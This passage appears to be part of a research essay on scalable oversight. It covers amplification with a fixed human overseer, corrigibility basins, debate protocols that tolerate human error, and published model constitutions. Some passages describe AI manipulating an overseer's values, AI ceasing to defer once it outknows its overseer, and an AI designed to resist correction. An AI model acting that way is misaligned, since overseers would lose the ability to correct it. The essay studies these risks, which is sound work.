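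The 37% figure assumes that rounds fail independently, at a constant rate, and that nothing repairs a failure. With the same H in every round, the failures are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the 0.1% is the chance that H has a blind spot that would ruin any round. All 1,000 rounds then succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is 99.9%. Even if failures were independent, the chance of success would rise to about 90% if later rounds caught and reversed nine failures in ten.

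However, the risk per round may rise instead of staying constant, because later rounds bring stranger questions and more powerful AIs. If the risk started at 0.1% and doubled each round, the chance of getting through ten rounds would be about 28%. Nobody has measured these rates, so the calculation can't show whether amplification would work. It does show that a fixed H helps most if the risk per round stays level, and Armstrong's point about new tasks and powers gives reason to doubt that it will.

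### What lies at the bottom of the basin?

Dai and Christiano also discussed whether an AI should be corrigible to a person as they were at the start or as they are now. Dai imagined an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for some value, answers every question truthfully, and still leaves the person convinced of something false. If corrigibility means loyalty to the person's original views, nothing pulls the AI back when it drifts from them. Loyalty to their current views does create a basin of attraction, which pulls the AI back towards those views, but the AI can move the basin by changing what the person believes.

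Christiano chose the current person because he thought no other option gives a basin of attraction. He accepted that the AI could move this basin, but wanted the AI to change people's values only in the way they would want. Dai worried that even small errors in the AI's understanding of how people would want their values to change could compound.

Keeping the same human overseer, H, would seem to prevent value drift on the overseer's side. If H returns with the same views in every round, the basin of attraction stays where it is. Keeping H fixed matters more than it first appears, because the basin moves if H's views do. But this protection is incomplete, since an unchanged H who hears the same biased argument in every round may be convinced by it every time.

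In 2022, Dai raised a further problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. The AI moves towards the overseer's preferences, but those preferences may distort what the overseer really values. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. The overseer and the AI would together end up with the right values only if there were a second basin of attraction, around the overseer's true values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could benefit from it too, which weakens one of Christiano's reasons for preferring corrigibility.

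One commenter guessed that the second basin exists but is thin in some directions. A system that checked its own reasoning for mistakes might remove them faster than it made new ones, since people are less likely to be wrong about general principles of good thinking than about particular values. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough when, by a generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full time on such questions.

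Another commenter thought the distortions would be disastrous only if they became permanent, and that corrigibility helps prevent this. Dai replied that the overseer's own attitudes could make the distortions permanent. If an AI had learned people's values directly, developers could at least examine what it had learned about how people want their values to change, and might notice a problem.

Dai's argument seems right. Using H as an anchor means keeping H the same so that the AI's values don't drift, but that also prevents H from correcting H's own mistakes.

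### Overseers who steer their successors

A human who returns in every round might also try to influence later rounds. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong imagines himself as H at an early stage, satisfied that he can resolve his own contradictory values but unwilling to trust the overseers of more powerful AIs. He might ask the copies for the wording most likely to persuade a later H, or for advice on which tasks to delay and which to rush. He could test the methods on himself. Distillation would then train the next AI on this manipulation.

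An overseer could have unselfish reasons for steering. Armstrong thinks it might look like the moral choice to someone who wants to prevent further drift. It might also tempt a person of strong faith who fears losing that faith by working with a more powerful AI.

If the same person, H, oversees every round, H has less reason to distrust a later overseer with the same character, but any trick that works on H today should also work on H in round twenty. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that the scheme depends on H trying to be corrigible and would fail with a fanatic. Careful selection should exclude fanatics more reliably than it excludes conscientious people who think they are preventing a disaster.

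Armstrong's general objection is that each round is a step in "a random walk in the space of minds", with local checks but nothing to direct the process toward a particular endpoint. Christiano's basin of attraction is meant to provide that endpoint. Keeping the same human, H, in every round also provides one, but only if H can tell whether each step moved toward it or away from it.

### Faults that appear after the tests

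The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that anyone could tell whether the values had stayed in place. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he describes engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they must also promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which lake tests can't show. Engineers manage such problems by calculating the forces of a storm and testing the strength of each part. Gillen thinks AI developers lack comparable theories and often deal with bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may hide the cause.

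He compares the storm to the situation after an AI has run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. In one example that bears directly on amplification, an AI might behave well by imagining what its overseer would say, but do this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. In early rounds it would consult H all the time. Once it knew more than H about everything, H's opinion would no longer matter to it, even though H had not changed.

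Gillen accepts that repeated testing improves the odds, but expects the improvement to stop once the visible problems are gone. In the toy model, H would correct a large share of the faults that H can see and almost none of the rest. After a few rounds, most of the remaining faults would be ones that H can't see.

Gillen concludes that this route to a corrigible AI is "near guaranteed to fail". That is much more confident than his evidence allows. He reached the conclusion by imagining how various designs could go wrong, a method he admits is hard to use without bias. One commenter asked why an AI could not notice a problem as it emerged and report it while it still wanted help. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but thought most such changes would be sudden. The commenter pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with long periods of suspicion before they change their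 minds. If an AI's values shifted that slowly, it would have time to warn H, and H would have a reason to look closer.

### Are real overseers fixed?

A company would have to use actual people for H, although the letter suggests a constant. They remember last month's cases, get tired, pick up new ideas from colleagues and eventually leave. Their standards shift, sometimes within a single session. If a team loses a fifth of its members each year, about a third of the original members remain after five years. One researcher has suggested reading H as "human process", because in practice H would probably be a group with software and outside advisers.

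A group's values could be steadier than one person's if the group kept good records and trained newcomers well. They could also drift without anyone changing their mind, if the people who joined had different views from those who left.

Software can be kept the same more strictly than a person can. Developers could freeze H′, the model that imitates H's decisions, and use it in every round, or they could use an overseer built from a lookup table. But a frozen H′ was trained only on questions from before it was frozen. When later rounds bring new questions, developers must either rely on H′ to extrapolate or collect new decisions from whoever is on the team by then.

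Christiano is fairly relaxed about some kinds of value change. He thinks it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of jobs, weaker family ties and declining religion have changed people's values in ways they don't endorse more than AI will. He expects an aligned AI to try to limit its own effect on them. He may be right, but the comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because those changes took place over centuries and a round of amplification might take months.

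### What AI companies hold constant

The main AI developers do not claim to keep the same human judge from one model to the next. The closest thing they have to a fixed reference is a written description of how their models should behave, which they revise often.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the document the final authority on these, and the company aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, partly to create artificial examples and rank responses. It covers the main Claude models, but some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

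The constitution replaced a version from May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the old version's main problems was that Claude struggled to apply it to new situations. Later rounds of amplification would face the same difficulty, because fixed instructions do not settle cases their writers never considered. Anthropic responded by changing the text to rely less on rigid rules and more on explained principles, while keeping some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

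OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group across departments approves them. An August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, removed guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

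A written text has some advantages over a human anchor. It does not tire, and anyone can compare two versions line by line. OpenAI points out that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit", whereas a person's values can change gradually without anyone stating the change. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Three new versions took effect in ten weeks between April and July 2026.

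But people and models still have to interpret the words. The instruction "Be honest" can stay the same for ten generations while the way they apply it to strange cases changes. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

The text can itself become part of the process it is supposed to stabilize. Several Claude models contributed to Anthropic's constitution, which the company then uses to train later Claude models. Their contributions could improve the document, much as a corrigible AI would help H correct its successors. They could also introduce one generation's bias into the standard for the next, and testing whether a model complies with that standard would not reveal the bias.

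Drift is harder to detect when the standard also changes. OpenAI found that newer models comply with the Model Spec better than older ones, but it notes that a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by more recent policies. Testing every generation against the original 2024 text as well would help separate changes in the models from changes in the standard.

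## What can be done when a question lies beyond the overseer's competence?

Keeping H or a written standard fixed does not provide a way to answer a question that H cannot judge. Some proposals accept that H will get such questions wrong and try to limit the damage. Others have the system leave those questions alone, or look for a better judge. Most of the work on limiting damage concerns debate, but it is also relevant to amplification because both methods build large conclusions from many small human judgements.

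### Letting a debater overrule some human answers

Both methods approximate an enormous computation in which people would answer every question in the tree. Training can at best reproduce the result of that full computation. Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, this result may be wrong no matter how well the debaters play.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule to deal with this. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues that it is false, and people answer the small questions on which the dispute turns. Bob also picks a set of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If R(x) = 1 marks the questions in Bob's set and μ is some agreed mix of questions, his set must satisfy

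Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

With perfect players, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every change Bob could make. Bob can choose to replace people's wrong answers with the right ones. So if people are wrong on at most a share ε of the mix, Alice can defend a statement only if she could also defend it before judges who never err. This holds even if the developers don't know which questions people get wrong.

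The guarantee covers only Alice's wins. She may lose while defending the truth, because Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones. Suppose all ten judgements behind a transit plan are favourable. Bob can defeat the plan by overruling one judgement if it needs all ten, but he has to overrule five if it needs any six. A loss for Alice means only that she did not establish the statement, so developers should treat the matter as uncertain unless she can defend the opposite statement.

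Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited abilities. Bob's set is also far too large to write down, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, whom he calls Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question in turn. Resetting Cliff every time keeps his choices consistent, and testing him on random questions from the mix shows whether he overrules people too often. But Cliff would need to think through a great deal in advance. Irving does not know how to build up Cliff's choices gradually, because different branches of the debate may contain overlapping questions.

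### How large should the allowance be?

Wei Dai offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the judges can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the judges' answers to all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the judges.

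The same thing could happen with a transit plan. If the mix contains a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers, while the case for the plan might depend on only 200. Dai asked whether Bob picks his set after seeing the main question. He apparently does in the version with Cliff, since the question comes before the freezing.

Bob's power also depends on which distribution of questions ε is measured over. If ε is a share of the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily face, then all the strange questions in a debate might fit within Bob's allowance. The guarantee would hold, but Alice could hardly ever win. If ε is a share of the induced distribution, the questions the debate actually sends to people, Bob's allowance covers fewer of the strange questions, but people may get far more than ε of the questions wrong, in which case the guarantee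 fails. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets a stricter condition for a person questioning a single AI. The AI's answers influence what the person asks next, so the limit on errors has to hold after every possible conversation, not just on average.

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε without true answers to check people against. Irving suggested checking people against larger expert teams, or setting ε by usefulness. In the second option, developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". A serious weakness is that it measures how much error the system can tolerate, not how much people make. If progress stops at 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the developers will settle just below 2% and lose the guarantee without noticing.

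Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a theory of human error that included more than a single rate. Tired people make scattered mistakes, while manipulated people make mistakes in a direction the manipulator can predict. Irving's rule works for both kinds as long as the total stays below ε, but a good manipulator might push it higher.

### Error tolerance since 2025

Later work on tolerating errors has mostly been mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a method meant to stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. It leaves systematic human error to future protocols. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists testing this method with human participants among the experiments still to do.

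*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets one debater, Bob, object when the other, Alice, makes a fragile argument. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, an error about a single paper could overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the paper's rule, Alice loses if her argument is that fragile.

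The sensitivity of an argument, ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice has to break her argument down through d levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and five levels, each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance. Each run needs one human judgement, whereas the full tree has 99⁵ final questions, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

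The proof defines the human answer to each final question as correct. The method therefore protects H from false subclaims and fragile arguments but not from H's own misjudgements. If it takes 17 errors to overturn a claim, the claim will survive a few unrelated ones, but a blind spot that affects many similar questions could cause all 17.

The second debater may not even be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how to check a single AI's work if its conclusion would survive wrong answers to a small share ε of the questions put to humans. One version needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles that number. They suggest that developers could make a conclusion more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. In amplification, those people would all be copies of H, so the majority answer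 would remove slips but leave the blind spots they share.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that a judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with s elementary steps, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. People could then spend days on a single judgement. But a huge conclusion may depend on a handful of human answers, so each of them has to be right.

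However, wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn from human verdicts without ever seeing the true answers. It constructs cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes with a faultless judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, 50 wrong verdicts could cause around a thousand mistakes. In ordinary online learning, mistakes eventually grow only about as fast as wrong labels.

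The researchers built these worst cases to prove a point, and typical training may go much better. The cases still give reason to doubt that, in amplification, a small share of bad decisions by H can do only a little harm to the next AI.

### Declining to answer

Irving has also looked for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions reaching people differ too much from ordinary ones. For example, if people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and developers can accept being wrong on 5%, the system could decline to answer whenever any question becomes more than five times as common as usual. A question that nobody ordinarily faces would always exceed this limit.

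Irving compares people's philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales but works across a wide range. Its limits began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory. He thinks people could likewise know roughly where their philosophical theories stop working without having better ones. Suppose people have only theory A, and the AIs have discovered a better theory B that people cannot understand or check. A debate might still establish that a question depends on using A outside the range where people have tested it, and the system would then decline to answer.

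The drawback is that the AIs know theory B but people cannot use it. Irving calls this a capability cap. He accepts that the cap would be ruinous if success required perfect solutions from theory B, perhaps because several AIs were competing and B gave a decisive edge. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that success does not require such solutions.

Dai was much less comfortable, because people can see that their formal theories of rational choice fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where the theories are right. Dai asked Irving to imagine an AI trained by debate that used Newtonian physics wherever it needed a physical answer, or relied on people who were bad at physics and at judging how to do science. The result could be disastrous, especially if adversaries looked for the questions on which the theory fails. Dai also pressed Irving on how competitive he expected his protocols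 to be, since a developer whose AI often declines to answer may lose to one whose AI always answers.

By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, more than fifty years before general relativity explained why. But many took the mismatch as a sign of an undiscovered planet, not of a limit to the theory. People may notice that something is wrong long before they know which questions to stop answering. This is harder still in philosophy, because no instrument measures how far a moral question lies from the familiar ones.

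*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what declining to answer might involve. It outlines an argument a developer could one day make that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. The agent handles research questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and the developers exclude any that involve value judgements. The debate returns no answer if slightly different estimates for the subclaims would change the conclusion. The paper also suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

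They do not think anyone could make a strong version of this argument yet. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts, and they leave open how low systematic error must be. They also assume that serious harm takes many bad actions, so that a few mistakes are tolerable, which would rule out a case like planning a whole economy.

Excluding value judgements makes their case more believable, but it also removes most of the questions on which values could drift. Amplification cannot exclude value judgements so easily, because H needs values to weigh the copies' reports against each other. If H declines a question in round six, the next AI learns to decline it too, and so does every later one until somebody supplies an answer. This prevents drift on that question but also prevents learning.

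### Admitting ignorance

Christiano hopes the system could recognise its own limits. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai raised two worries about how an amplified team would learn what people value. At first the team would have to improvise, without the instincts people use to understand each other. Later it would have to improve its methods, and it might make them worse, improve them too slowly or settle on a wrong one without realising it.

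Christiano replied that nobody has to use amplification for the long-run problem, and that the system is "free to admit ignorance or delegate to a different process". He wanted an AI that could talk sensibly with people about the risk and act reasonably given what it could and could not do.

Dai answered that this already takes philosophical skill. The system must recognise that a question is beyond its competence and know which process should handle it, or the user must be skilled enough to notice the problem and overrule the system. An overseer who improvised a method without a theory behind it has no obvious way to know where the method stops working. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. An AI that behaved reasonably in the short run would already have to be sophisticated enough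 to avoid catastrophic overconfidence.

People do sometimes make that simple error. The lay participants studied by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them. H would have better help, but the value of letting H decline questions depends heavily on how well H can recognize the ones H would get wrong. Suppose H would get 30% of strange questions wrong. If H declines 60% of those and only 10% of the rest, the error rate among the answers H gives falls to 16%. If H cannot tell the difference and declines 10% of both, the error rate stays at 30%.

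Christiano also doubted that philosophy deserved special treatment, because an AI might fail to learn thousands of other important human abilities, such as negotiating treaties, writing laws or foreseeing problems five years ahead. Dai thought an AI could replace many of these with a few general ones, including planning from consequences and learning from historical data. But planning from consequences requires knowing which consequences are good, so a failure to learn people's values, or to do philosophy well, would affect many other tasks. That seems a good reason to treat learning values and doing philosophy separately from the other abilities. A system that misjudges its own philosophical limits also can't reliably identify when it needs help.

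### Overseers who choose when to face something new

If H should hand a question over, someone else must be better able to judge it. In 2018 Dai proposed idealised people for this role, such as computer simulations of whole human brains. They would live together in a familiar and supportive virtual world, out of reach of anyone who wanted to manipulate them. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to whatever these people concluded after long reflection.

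Nobody can run simulations of idealised people, so the AI would start by learning from real people as a guide to what the idealised ones would say. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be able to work out the idealised conclusions without their help.

Another participant doubted that sheltered people would judge better than people who actually live with a problem, and cited Christopher Hitchens, who changed his mind about waterboarding after undergoing it. Christiano replied that the point of the idealisation is to let people choose the experiences they think would best help them reach correct views, without the limits that technology and competition impose on everyone else. Dai added that idealised people would never have to deal with strange new inputs before they were ready. The critic accepted this and withdrew the objection.

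The reply answers the charge that idealised people would know too little of life, but they would have to choose their experiences using the judgement they already have. Someone sure that waterboarding is acceptable may see no need to try it. Hitchens tried it after other people offered him the chance. Someone who expects a permanent, pleasant drug to improve their outlook may take it and never want to reconsider.

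Idealised people might also have their own reasons to avoid a useful experience. Dai had pointed out that they could look after themselves instead of the real people depending on them. The critic gave the example of an idealised person who refuses to be waterboarded, even though the experience matters for deciding what to do for the real person. Christiano accepted that idealisation can distort people in some ways, and added that they might conclude they were living in a simulation and behave differently. A third commenter thought that the idealised people would probably be imperfect predictions of real ones, perhaps staying sane for only an hour at a time. Their advantage would come from their surroundings, and without those they would be as vulnerable as anybody else.

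HCH is already a modest idealisation of this kind, because every copy of H starts fresh and is shielded from the world. But a copy that works for at most a day has no time to prepare for a disturbing new idea, let alone live with it for a year.

Dai's proposal also reduces people's control over the AI. All the real people might become corrupted in the same direction, so Dai wanted the AI to resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal. This protects everyone from drift if the AI understands the idealised people correctly. But if it has misunderstood them, it will resist the correction it needs, and Christiano's idea of corrigibility would no longer apply.

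### Training the overseers

Developers can also try to improve the real overseers. The participant who raised the Hitchens example hoped that well-trained supervisors would pass on their habits of thought, so that an AI would consider whether people were ready for a new technology before handing it over. Christiano also expects overseers to need training but thinks most human weaknesses will remain. Dai worried that if a small group of trained supervisors decided what every AI could do, that power might corrupt them, and thought it would be hard to find training that reliably prevented this.

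The evidence is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training people to oversee automated systems seem inconsistent. Despite their long training, philosophers were still influenced by the order in which they saw moral cases. Carro and colleagues report that the benefits of debate transferred to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant.

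Training works best with feedback, which requires known answers. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's judgements with the truth in fields such as mathematics, but they warn that good results there may not carry over to fields without clear answers. Researchers could test this by training people with feedback in one field and measuring their errors in an unrelated one.

In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether raters would help an AI more if they discussed their views first, had more time to reflect, or had their confident judgments weighted more heavily. It also points to research in which the best use of limited time is to decide both very easy and very hard choices quickly. That makes sense when an overseer could settle fifty ordinary questions in the hour a hopeless one would take. But an overseer who followed this advice during amplification would hurry through the new moral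 questions, and the AI would learn those hasty verdicts along with the careful ones.

The agenda assumes that the quality of each AI output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it yet. This is reasonable for computer code, which either works or doesn't. Part of the disagreement is whether it is also true of verdicts on the creatures in Dai's computer game.

### Writing part of the problem down

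Irving also suggests asking people fewer questions. The small components of an oversight method can include ordinary software as well as human judgements. Developers who understand a subject fairly well could write exact rules for part of it and check them against people's judgements on familiar cases. Software would then apply the rules to cases that people would judge badly, leaving fewer questions for people at the next stage.

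Suppose a city wants every station to be easy to reach in a wheelchair. People could check a proposed rule about ramps and lifts against 50 stations they know, and software could then apply it to 5,000 planned ones. That works because the planned stations are much like the existing ones. But a rule for which beings are sentient might agree with every human verdict on dogs, rocks and people, and still be wrong about creatures inside a computer. The rule, like H, would be reliable only on cases similar to those people had checked.

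Irving acknowledged that the method requires formalising the philosophical questions to some degree, which may be hard. Dai thought this made the method basically unworkable, because flaws in formal philosophical theories can take so long to find. Their disagreement matters less for the factual parts of a large plan. Partly formalising those could leave H more time for the rest.

In the 2018 discussion, Dai described a more ambitious version. Researchers would work out what people are doing when they do philosophy, then program or teach an AI to do it, so that the AI could find out on its own what is good and researchers would not have to write it down. The critic objected that thousands of years of thought had produced little agreement on what is good. Dai replied that all that thought was a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do, and that few people had worked on the narrower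 problem of what doing philosophy consists of.

If such an AI existed, people would still have to judge whether its way of doing philosophy was sound before relying on its conclusions, and H might be no better at that than at the original questions. Dai thought somebody would probably build an unsafe AI before anyone had time to work out these ideas and apply them safely.
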